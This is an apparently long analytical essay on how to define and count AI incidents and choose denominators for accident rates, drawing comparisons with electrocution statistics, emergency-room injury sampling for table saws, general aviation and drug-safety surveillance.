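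It is also hard to say which output counts as the wrong one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so the harm may build up over many replies. It is even harder to establish causation. People already in danger may turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, so a death after long conversations does not by itself show that the conversations contributed, though they could still have made a bad situation worse.

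In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call in which fraudsters used generated voices and faces to impersonate his colleagues. The maker of a voice generator may never learn about a crime like this. The software contributed to the loss, but it worked as its users intended. Criminals impersonated executives long before they could generate voices, so some of these frauds would presumably have succeeded without AI.

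Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a form for recording such cases. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, including how the AI system relates to the incident. The possible answers include direct cause, contributing factor and human error, but a single answer covers both overreliance and intentional misuse. An accident rate should separate these two, because the number of frauds depends heavily on how many criminals use the tool, whereas the number of misled passengers depends more on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much people trust it. The name and version of the AI system are optional, so a complete report may not identify which system's accident rate it belongs to.

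The OECD's definition of an incident covers all four cases if a temporary loss of data counts as harm. The European definition of a serious incident would exclude the C$650 refund. It might include the database loss and the fraud as serious harm to property, and it would include the suicide if the conversations led to it, even indirectly. California's law would probably include none of them. Depending on the definition, the count could therefore be anywhere from zero to four.

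### Involvement and causation

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. If someone dies, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link. These rules are a sensible way to prompt investigations, but they make the incident count depend partly on how readily companies suspect their own products.

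Transport authorities mostly count involvement, which lets NHTSA and Waymo count a death or an injury after a crash without deciding who was to blame. A hospital equivalent would be the number of adverse outcomes per AI-assisted decision. Santoro points out that even an accurate measurement of that rate could not show that AI caused the outcomes. Showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care.

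Suppose a hospital counts 200 bad outcomes in 10,000 AI-assisted decisions, a rate of 2%. It can't tell from that count alone whether the assistant reduced or increased bad outcomes. If 3% of comparable unassisted decisions end badly, the assistant has apparently prevented about 100 bad outcomes on balance, but if only 1% do, it has apparently added about 100.

The two groups of decisions also have to be comparable. Doctors may consult the assistant mostly about difficult patients, which would make it look dangerous even if it helped. Randomly assigning cases to assisted and unassisted doctors deals with this, and some studies of AI in a single job do this. But the comparison still measures only the net effect. An assistant that prevented 150 bad outcomes and caused 50 would look the same as one that prevented 100 and caused none, and the comparison would not show which patients the assistant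 had harmed.

It is often unclear what people would have done without a general assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a child's medicine might otherwise have phoned a pharmacist, searched the web or guessed. Waymo could more easily compare its cars with human drivers, because people already drive on the same streets.

Most published "rates" for general-purpose AI avoid these difficulties by counting outputs. Some are error rates on test questions. Others are misbehaviour rates, meaning the share of a system's outputs that a fixed grading procedure flags as undesired, whether or not they harm anyone. Transport accident rates count crashes. A misbehaviour rate is more like the share of miles on which a driver speeds or drifts out of the lane, which would be useful to know and is probably related to crashes, but is not an accident rate. Converting an AI error rate into a harm rate would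 also require measuring how often people act on a bad answer and how often doing so causes damage.

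## Choosing what to divide by

The choice of unit can determine whether an AI system appears to be getting safer or more dangerous. Suppose an assistant is involved in 30 harmful events one year and 40 the next. It has a million users in both years, but the number of messages they send doubles from 60 million to 120 million. Events per million users rise by a third, from 30 to 40, while events per million messages fall by a third, from 0.50 to 0.33.

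Both calculations are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

events per user = events per message × messages per user

Each message was a third less likely to lead to harm in the second year than in the first, but the average user sent 120 messages instead of 60 and so faced a greater risk. An engineer checking whether the latest safety work helped would probably divide accidents by messages, while a health ministry concerned with the risk to each person would divide by users.

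This reading assumes that the new messages resemble the old ones. If the extra 60 million were all small talk that couldn't have hurt anybody, only 60 million messages in the second year carried any risk. Their rate rose by a third, to 0.67 per million, and the apparent improvement came from padding the denominator. The totals don't reveal which of these happened. (With so few events, the rise from 30 to 40 could also be chance.)

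### The candidate units

Users and messages are only two of the options. In the table, a token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.

| Unit | What it measures | Who holds the figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | People who used the system in some period | The provider, which often publishes a rounded total | Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who uses it all day |
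| User-week | One person active in one week | The provider | It hides how much people used the system that week, and the same person may count 52 times a year |
| Conversation | One thread of messages | The provider | It has no fixed length, and the app's design affects when a new one starts |
| Message | One message from the user, one reply, or both, depending on who counts | The provider | Harm can build up over many messages |
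| Token | The volume of text | The provider, and customers who pay by the token | Wordier answers lower the rate without making anyone safer |
| Task | One job given to an agent | The customer, and sometimes the provider | A job can take seconds or days |
| Agent-hour | One hour of an agent running | Whoever runs the agent | A faster agent does more in an hour, good and bad |
| Decision influenced | One choice that somebody made with the system's help | The organisation that made it, if it kept a record | A trivial influence counts as much as a decisive one |
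| Money spent | What customers paid | The provider and its customers | A price cut raises the rate, and free use counts for nothing |

Providers hold most of these figures and have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues write that the operator of an AI system often has the fullest record of exposure, so an evaluation may need the operator's help. They add that outsiders then need to see how the operator defined and counted everything.

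Without the operator's records, researchers need a substitute. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star projects they like. The study adds up the stars of eight leading deepfake projects and halves the weight of a star every two years. This total may roughly follow the spread of the tools, but people can star a project without ever using it, or make a thousand deepfakes without starring anything.

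The number of decisions AI influences is often unknown, even when the number of organisations using it is known. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. He argues that measuring discrimination would require the number of individual hiring decisions that AI shaped. Employers don't have to disclose that number, the software's vendors don't report it, and no regulator tracks it.

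### Outputs, decisions and patients

Hospitals keep better records than most employers, but they still have to choose among several units. Santoro discusses three for health care.

A hospital could count every output of a model, including risk scores and warnings that no clinician sees. One hospital stay can generate hundreds of outputs, mostly in the background, and current record systems can't trace which one may have contributed to a patient's injury. The hospital could instead count AI-assisted decisions, in which a clinician responds to a system's recommendation. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, though better logging could fix that. Or it could count patient encounters in which any AI system was active. This is the easiest figure to estimate from existing data, but it gives an encounter in which AI played a trivial part the same weight as one in which AI largely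 determined the diagnosis.

Suppose that in one year at a hospital, AI is active in 10,000 encounters, clinicians make 40,000 AI-assisted decisions, the models produce 2 million outputs, and there are 10 injuries. That is one injury per 1,000 encounters, per 4,000 decisions or per 200,000 outputs. If the hospital then installs a background monitor that doubles the number of outputs, the rate per output halves, even if the number of injuries stays the same.

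Santoro says each unit implies a different theory of responsibility, but he doesn't spell the theories out. Dividing by outputs treats an injury as a product defect, which points towards the company that built the model. Dividing by decisions points towards the clinician who accepted or rejected the advice, and towards whoever designed how the clinician and the model work together. Dividing by encounters seems to point towards the hospital, which chose to have the system running while it cared for the patient. This doesn't settle legal liability, but a vendor has an obvious reason to prefer outputs.

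He also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. A system might be safe for most patients but considerably less safe for a small group, and a single figure for the whole hospital would hide the difference.

### Conversations about suicide

The same choice affects how large a problem looks in the best-known figures on a general assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

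The user figure, about one person in 670, gives a sense of how many people may need help. The Decoder multiplied it by roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. The message figure, one in 2,000, makes the subject look like a tiny part of what ChatGPT does. It is more useful to an engineer building a detector, who needs to know how rare such messages are.

The two percentages also count different things. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages a distressed person sends.

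OpenAI reports signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. These figures allow a better comparison because OpenAI describes the sign in the same words for both units. If both figures cover the same week and the average user sends 50 messages in it, the people showing attachment send about 10 such messages each. If everyone then sent more messages about programming and other ordinary matters, raising the average to 100, the message figure would fall to 0.015% although nobody had become less attached.

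The length of the period also matters when dividing by the number of users. A person who goes through a crisis in March won't appear in a count for a week in June. If the same users were active every week of a year, and 0.15% of them had a conversation with signs of suicidal planning each week, the share who had at least one during the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if it was the same people every week, to 7.8%, if it was different people each time.

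Both percentages measure users' distress. A person may write about suicide and get a good answer, so neither is a failure rate for the model. They are closer to a measure of exposure, since the model can give a bad answer to someone in crisis only when someone in crisis writes. If 2% of the replies to the flagged messages were bad, that would be one bad reply per 50 flagged messages, but only one per 100,000 messages overall. The broader denominator makes the failure look negligible because it includes so many messages in which the failure couldn't have happened.

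OpenAI reported the model's failures separately. It estimated that an update had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but didn't give the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91% of the updated model's responses met the guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

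Even the distress figures are uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases, and because real cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the figure. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000 would give a figure of 0.05% even if nobody had mentioned suicide. Counting by message can also miss cases, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread across several messages, as OpenAI notes in a later discussion of how ChatGPT recognises context.

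### Tasks that last seconds or days

An agent has many more chances to do damage when rebuilding a company's billing system than when looking up a date, but each job counts as one task. This is a problem with dividing by tasks, even though a task seems the natural unit because it is what the customer asks for.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it, regardless of how long the AI takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

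By this measure, the tasks that models can finish are getting longer very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

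An agent's accident rate per task depends on how long its tasks are. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a damaging mistake in each minute's worth of human work, a five-minute task goes wrong about 0.05% of the time. A 40-hour task contains 2,400 such minutes, so the chance of at least one damaging mistake is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 21%. That is more than 400 times the rate for the five-minute task, even though the chance of error per minute is the same.

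If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If customers handed over jobs ten times as long, and a new model halved the chance of damage per minute, accidents per task would still rise about fivefold, as long as they remained fairly rare. A customer might reasonably conclude that agents had become more dangerous, when the rise came from agents doing far more work per task.

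Dividing instead by hours of human work would separate short jobs from long ones, but failures don't accumulate at a steady rate per hour. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The content of the task evidently mattered a great deal, even among tasks of similar length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs. These results concern unfinished tasks rather than damage, but they make it doubtful that two hours of human work carry twice the risk of one hour.

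The hours are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

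An hour of work on a test may not correspond to an hour of office work either. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR compares them to work given to a new hire who lacks background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A failure rate per hour from METR's tasks could therefore be far too low for the work companies give their agents.

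Agent-hours are easier to measure because a computer can log them, but dividing by them penalises speed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If the scores are read as shares of tasks completed, failures per task fell by a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. But failures per agent-hour rose by half, from 0.27 to 0.41, because the new model attempts nearly twice as many tasks in an hour. Most customers would prefer the new model, but the rate per agent-hour would make it look like the worse choice.

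### Is a mile more uniform?

Miles differ in risk, as the gap between human crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix shows, but every mile is the same length. Two companies that add up their miles are therefore counting the same unit, and neither can create more miles by redesigning an app. A chat provider, by contrast, could double its number of conversations by starting a new thread after every ten minutes of silence.

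Tokens come closest to having a fixed size, but different models divide the same text differently, and some write out long reasoning before they answer. More importantly, miles are useful for counting crashes because almost every mile carries some risk of one, rather than because miles have a fixed size. A car moving on a public road can nearly always hit something. A conversation about a birthday rhyme carries essentially no risk of a medicine overdose, so including it in the denominator for overdoses is like including the hours a car spends in a locked garage when measuring crashes.

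Flights are a useful unit even though one may last 40 minutes and another 15 hours, because most airline accidents happen around take-off and landing, and every completed flight has one of each. For an AI agent, the equivalent unit may be an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database, sending a payment or emailing a customer. Operators can often log these actions, and a week-long task with 300 of them would count for more than a quick search with none. Counting these actions wouldn't work for an assistant that only gives advice, because the action that matters happens after the user has closed the chat.

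## How harm is counted for electricity, power tools and medicines

Electricity has at least as many uses as a general assistant, and it is measured in fixed units. Utilities meter every kilowatt-hour for billing, so the exposure data are excellent. Even so, safety statisticians divide deaths or fires by the number of people, workers or products, and hardly ever by kilowatt-hours. Most of their reasons also apply to AI.

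### Electricity

*Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023), written for the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that about 720 Americans died from electric shocks in accidents involving household products from 2011 to 2020. It puts the 2020 rate at 0.28 deaths per million people. These figures exclude deaths at work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts separately and divides by the number of full-time workers.

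American homes use very roughly 1.5 trillion kilowatt-hours a year and had about 100 of these deaths a year in 2018–2020, or one death per 15 billion kilowatt-hours. This rate has little to do with danger. A fatal shock can use as little as a hundred-thousandth of a kilowatt-hour (a tenth of an ampere at 120 volts for three seconds), while an electric water heater uses thousands of kilowatt-hours a year and rarely electrocutes anybody. If every household replaced its old light bulbs with efficient ones, the death rate per kilowatt-hour would rise even though nobody would be in more danger.

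Dividing by population works better for electricity because nearly every American uses it every day, so the population is close to the number of people exposed. That is true only once almost everyone uses a technology. Deaths per million people from a new kind of heater would rise as more people bought it, even if each heater became safer. Harms from AI per million people could rise in the same way while its use is growing.

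However, a rate per person gives a regulator little idea of what to fix. The CPSC can require changes to products but not to electricity itself, so its staff assign deaths and fires to types of product. Ranking products by fires alone would miss other dangers. *Consumers Can Prevent Home Electrical Fires*, a 1990 CPSC notice, lists electric ranges and ovens as the products involved in the most home electrical fires, but household wiring as the product involved in the most deaths from those fires. Electrocutions mostly involved wiring, power tools, and metal ladders or antennas that touched power lines.

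The rate depends partly on the rules for assigning deaths to products. Hanway and colleagues count the death of someone who drills into a live wire, because a drill is a consumer product, but not the death of someone who touches a power line directly. Many death certificates don't mention a product or say whether the victim was at work. Only 410 records clearly met the definition, and most of the gap between 410 and 720 comes from dividing the unclear records in the same proportions as the clear ones. An earlier edition excluded certificates that mentioned no product, and dropping that rule raised the estimate for 2011–2013 from 40 deaths a year to between 50 and 70.

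Longer comparisons are even less reliable. Older CPSC figures show 1.4 deaths per million people in 1985 and 0.9 in 1995, several times the recent rates. Home electricity has probably become safer since then, but the commission also narrowed its definition, which alone cut the 2002 rate by about two-thirds.

The staff also found deaths from fractal wood burning, a use that no appliance maker had planned for. Hobbyists run high-voltage current through wood to burn branching patterns into it, often with parts from a microwave oven. The CPSC had no reports of deaths from this before 2016, but it had 54 in 2018–2020, about a third of all the product electrocutions reported to it. Without them, reported deaths would have averaged about 37 a year in that period, compared with 35 in 2011–2015. So nearly all of the increase came from this new use rather than from appliances becoming more dangerous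 in ordinary use.

The staff could see this because they read each certificate's description and could add a category. With a fixed list of products, they would have recorded many of these deaths as microwave accidents. People who collect incident reports about AI need to be able to do the same, since people find new uses for a general assistant far more often than for a microwave.

### Table saws and a sample of hospitals

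Every death in the United States produces a certificate, but there is no national file of minor injuries such as cut fingers. Injuries are also far more common than deaths. CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* estimates that 38.8 million people, or 11.5 per 100, sought medical attention that year for an injury related to a consumer product.

The commission uses the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) to track injuries that reach an emergency department. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes a sample of about 100 of the country's more than 5,000 hospitals with emergency departments. According to CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) Online*, the commission groups hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draws a random sample from each group.

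Each injury in the sample then stands for several. If a group contains 500 hospitals and ten of them take part, each injury treated at those ten counts as about 50. The national estimate is the sum over all the groups:

N = Σ (Hₖ / hₖ) × nₖ

Here Hₖ is the number of hospitals in group k, hₖ is the number of them in the sample, and nₖ is the number of injuries that the sampled hospitals treated. (The real weights also allow for complications such as hospitals that stop taking part.)

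These estimates are best known for their use in a long argument about table saws. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule, records 655 blade injuries at the sampled hospitals in 2021. The commission scaled these up to 30,000 nationally, about 46 for each recorded case, with a 95% confidence interval from 24,100 to 35,900. A few hundred cases can support a usable national figure if the hospitals are not chosen for convenience.

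Sampling does not correct bad records. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that the system still produces tens of thousands of errors a year, even though hospital staff and outside coders have reviewed the files by hand. The CPSC also warns that the products are associated with the injuries but did not necessarily cause them.

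To get a rate, the commission divided injuries by its economists' estimate of the number of saws in use.

| Year | Estimated blade injuries | Estimated saws in use | Injuries per 10,000 saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 8.7 million | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 8.3 million | 37.2 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 8.8 million | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 10.0 million | 29.9 |

The rate fell by almost a quarter between 2020 and 2021. About half of the drop came from fewer injuries and half from an extra 1.2 million saws. The CPSC found no statistically significant trend over the whole period, and a single year's change could easily be chance. Its margin of error for 2021, from 24.0 to 35.7 injuries per 10,000 saws, accounts for the sampling of hospitals but not for uncertainty in the number of saws, which is also an estimate.

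The number of saws in use is also a poor measure of how much people use them. A saw that sits unused all year counts as much as one that a carpenter runs every day, and the CPSC acknowledges that it didn't consider changes in how people used their saws. If many of the extra saws in 2021 belonged to people who rarely used them, the rate would have fallen even if cutting was no safer. Dividing an assistant's accidents by its registered users has the same weakness.

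The rate was still good enough to show whether better blade guards had prevented many injuries. Since 2010, a voluntary standard has required new saws to come with one, and a growing share of the saws in use had it. If the guards had prevented many injuries, injuries per saw should have fallen, but they hardly changed. In a special study of injuries from 2017, the commission's staff found that most happened on saws with no guard fitted. Among the injured, people whose saws came with the new guard seemed to have removed it about as often as people with the old kind removed theirs. There was also weak evidence in the study that saws with the new guard were somewhat less risky, so it may have helped the people who left it on.

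On this evidence, the commission proposed requiring saws that stop or retract the blade quickly enough to limit a cut to 3.5 millimetres. It withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, a page from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group that opposed the proposal. An AI company could see the same flat trend after adding a safeguard if its customers switch the safeguard off or click through the warnings. To find out whether they do, it would have to record whether the safeguard was on, both in accidents and in ordinary use.

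A series like this also depends on hospitals doing the same work for many years. Carrier Management (2025) reported that, because of staff cuts at another agency, NEISS would stop collecting data on car accidents and adverse drug effects. By 2026 the sample was down to roughly 70 hospitals in 36 states, according to Route Fifty. CPSC (2026) expects a new version, NEISS-R, to be fully in effect by the start of 2027, with a contractor automatically filtering electronic records from 100 hospitals. This may well be an improvement, but software will probably pick out a somewhat different number of injuries than human coders did, so part of any change in the 2027 count could come from the new method.

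### Flying for many purposes

General aviation is a respectable precedent for using a single figure for very mixed uses. It covers most civil flying apart from airlines and charter flights. It includes student pilots practising landings, families on weekend trips, crop-sprayers and company jets. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aviation accidents, publishes one rate for all of it, which in recent years has been roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours.

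The board also breaks the accidents down by the purpose of the flight. The FAA surveys a sample of aircraft owners about how long they flew and for what purpose, so analysts can divide crop-spraying accidents by crop-spraying hours. Personal flying has a much higher rate than corporate flying with professional crews, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. The breakdown works only because the accident investigators and the survey use matching categories. If an AI company sorted its conversations into "education" and "work" while a regulator sorted accidents into "medical" and "legal", nobody could calculate a rate for any of the four.

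### Medicines in trials and after approval

Medicine has the most developed methods for counting harm from a product whose risks vary with the user and the purpose. The counting also starts under controlled conditions, because a company usually tests a new drug for one use in a trial before selling it. Researchers count adverse events. An adverse event is any harm that happens to a patient during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. They usually measure exposure in patient-years, where one patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

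Suppose 1,000 people start a drug, and 600 take it for a year while 400 stop after an average of three months. Together they contribute 600 + 400 × 0.25 = 700 patient-years. If 14 of them have a serious infection while taking the drug, the rate is 14/700, or 2 per 100 patient-years. Dividing by the number of patients would give 1.4%, which looks better only because researchers watched the 400 who stopped for such a short time. If a comparison group on a placebo has 1.2 serious infections per 100 patient-years, the drug appears to add 0.8 per 100 patient-years.

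A large total can consist of many short exposures, as with Daniels and Tudor's million one-hour software runs. A thousand people who each take a drug for a month contribute about 83 patient-years, but they would not show whether the drug causes liver damage that begins in the tenth month. Trial rates also apply only to the dose, kind of patient and disease studied. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that a company must show that its drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. This requirement does not cover other uses a doctor might try.

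Once a drug is on sale, nobody follows every patient, so researchers often estimate exposure from sales or prescriptions. A common unit is the World Health Organization's defined daily dose, the assumed average daily amount for an adult who takes the drug for its main purpose. For paracetamol it is 3 grams, or six 500-milligram tablets. Sales of 3 million such tablets equal 500,000 defined daily doses, or about 1,370 patient-years.

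This is a rough measure. Most people take paracetamol for a day or two rather than a year, children take less than adults, and many tablets stay in the cupboard until they expire. But it lets researchers add up packets of different sizes and strengths and compare use between countries. Someone could define a similar standard amount for an AI system that drafts clinic notes, such as the notes from one doctor's ordinary day. For a general assistant, the amount would be arbitrary, because the definition depends on a main purpose and a general assistant doesn't have one.

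### Finding a reaction without counting patients

Trials are too small to catch rare reactions, so regulators also collect reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year. Dividing the number of reports by sales does not give a true rate of harm.

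FDA says the reports can't be used to estimate how often events occur. Many are duplicates or incomplete, the agency hasn't verified them, and the underlying disease or another drug may have caused the event. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a notice on the system's public dashboard saying that the data alone cannot support comparisons between products or over time. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* identifies a more basic problem, that the reports contain nothing about people who took the drug and stayed well.

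Knowing the exposure would solve only half of the problem. The expected number of reports of a reaction is

reports = E × r × q

where E is the exposure, r is the true rate of the reaction, and q is the share of cases that somebody reports. A company may know E quite well from its sales, but 40 reports of liver injury could still mean 40 injuries or 4,000, depending on q. That share can also change suddenly. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017), from the European Medicines Agency, lists publicity about unfounded fears among the reasons why reports of a drug can increase without any new danger.

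Regulators work around this by comparing reports about one drug with reports about other drugs. Suppose a database holds 2,000 reports about one drug, 40 of which name a particular reaction, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 500 of which name it.

| | This reaction | Anything else | All reports | Share naming this reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

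The proportional reporting ratio is the share of the drug's reports that name the reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. Here it is 2%/0.5% = 4. The drug has 40 such reports out of 2,000, and would have about ten if its share matched that of the other drugs.

The drug has E × r × q reports of this reaction and E × t × q reports in total, where t is its rate for all reactions together. Dividing the first by the second leaves r/t. E and q cancel, so the method needs no exposure data. It does assume that people are about as likely to report this reaction as any other.

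Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the method on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. They flagged a combination of drug and reaction if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce, and it is over 80 in the example above. They found 481 signals, or possible hazards that deserve a closer look. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions shows that the method can find real ones, but it doesn't show how many the method missed.

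Even a high ratio still doesn't measure risk. The cancelling leaves r/t, the reaction's share of all the drug's reactions, which can be larger for a safe drug than for a dangerous one. Suppose that, in every 100,000 patients, drug A causes 4 cases of liver injury and 196 other reactions, and drug B causes 40 cases of liver injury and 7,960 other reactions. If people report all of them equally, liver injury makes up 2% of the reports on A and 0.5% of those on B. With a background share of 0.5%, A has a ratio of 4 and B has a ratio of 1, although B causes liver injury ten times as often. A drug that made every reaction four times as common would have a ratio of 1 for each of them.

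Reports on other drugs can also hide a problem, which EMA calls masking. If another drug in the database had 1,500 more reports of the same reaction, the other drugs' share would rise to about 2%, and the first drug's ratio would fall from 4 to about 1. EMA recommends considering separate calculations for subgroups, such as age groups or regions. In large international databases, this approach has found more real reactions with fewer false alarms.

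Researchers often forget these limits. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian drug-safety researchers, criticizes the growing number of papers that use such ratios to claim causation, estimate incidence or rank drugs by safety. According to the review, the ratios are valuable for spotting rare and unpredictable reactions early, as long as clinicians then read the individual reports, but they correlate weakly with measured risks.

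The ratio is appealing for AI because outsiders know little about exposure. If invented legal citations made up 2% of the complaints about one assistant and 0.5% of those about the others, the difference should be investigated. But an assistant sold mainly to lawyers would get that ratio even if it invented citations no more often than its competitors, because its users ask for more citations. Evans and colleagues traced some signals about medicines to patients' underlying diseases, which is the same kind of mistake. Computing the ratio only among complaints from lawyers would help, if the reports recorded who was complaining.

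### Off-label prescribing

Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a disease or kind of patient, or at a dose, that the approval doesn't cover. This is called off-label use. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that the FDA has traditionally regulated drugs but not the practice of medicine. Off-label use is often reasonable, and it makes up more than half of the use of cancer drugs. It is the closest medicine comes to the open-ended use of a general assistant, because users think of purposes beyond those the maker tested the product for.

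Even counting off-label use is difficult. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found that the off-label share of children's prescriptions ranged from 3.3% outside clinics in Italy to 94% in newborn intensive care in Ireland. Most of that gap must reflect differences between the patients, but people also classify the same prescriptions differently. In *Polypharmacy in Pediatric Palliative Care*, physicians classified 18.4% of 951 drug treatments as off-label, while pharmacists reviewing the same treatments classified 32.9% as off-label.

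Researchers can compare a prescription with an official list of approved uses. In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) used 9,872 pairs of a drug and an approved use to examine about 1.6 million American prescriptions. A general-purpose AI assistant has no comparable list. Its terms of service may forbid some uses, but hardly anyone has tested the others individually.

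The most useful study is *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, by Eguale and colleagues, because it measured separate rates of adverse drug events for on-label and off-label use. It drew on electronic records in which doctors entered the reason for each prescription and the outcome of the treatment. The study covered 46,021 adults and 151,305 new prescriptions, of which 11.8% were off-label (Healio, 2015). Four-fifths of the off-label prescriptions lacked strong scientific evidence.

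There were 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 patient-months of approved use and 19.7 per 10,000 of off-label use, or about 1.5 and 2.4 per 100 patient-years. The off-label rate was 58% higher, and still 44% higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences they couldn't adjust for, since doctors may prescribe off-label when the usual treatments have failed.

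Scientific support for a use seems to have mattered more than official approval. MDedge gives a rate of 12.5 for approved uses, 13.2 for off-label uses with strong scientific support, and 21.7 for off-label uses without it. If the same holds for AI, uses that the maker didn't plan for aren't especially worrying in themselves, but harm from untested uses should be counted separately.

An overall rate would have hidden most of this. If off-label prescriptions also made up 11.8% of treatment time, the rate for all prescriptions was about 13.3 per 10,000 patient-months, only slightly above the rate for approved uses. Rates also differed much more between kinds of drug than between kinds of use. Drugs for infections had 66.2 events per 10,000 patient-months, compared with 8.4 for a group that includes asthma inhalers.

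Eguale and colleagues could calculate these rates only because the doctors had recorded why they prescribed each drug. Doctors usually leave the reason off a prescription, and the researchers recommend that future health records include both the reason for a treatment and its outcome.

### Borrowing these methods for AI

AI providers can often work out from their logs what each chat was for, because a conversation usually shows what the user wanted. A drug company sees only that a pharmacy sold a packet. Drug companies are more likely to learn about outcomes, because a patient who develops a rash may well go back to the doctor, who records it, while an AI provider rarely learns what happened after a chat. An AI provider could therefore have good exposure figures for each purpose but few recorded harms to divide by them.

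The CPSC samples hospitals in groups to make sure that it includes children's hospitals, and an AI provider could study rare uses in a similar way. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns a child's medicine. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten of these, far too few to estimate an error rate. The provider could sort the conversations by subject, review 1,000 about children's medicines and 9,000 about everything else, and weight each group by its share of all conversations. That would give a usable error rate for this dangerous subject without distorting the overall rate. The provider would still need to recognise these conversations reliably, because any it filed under another subject would remain rare in the sample.

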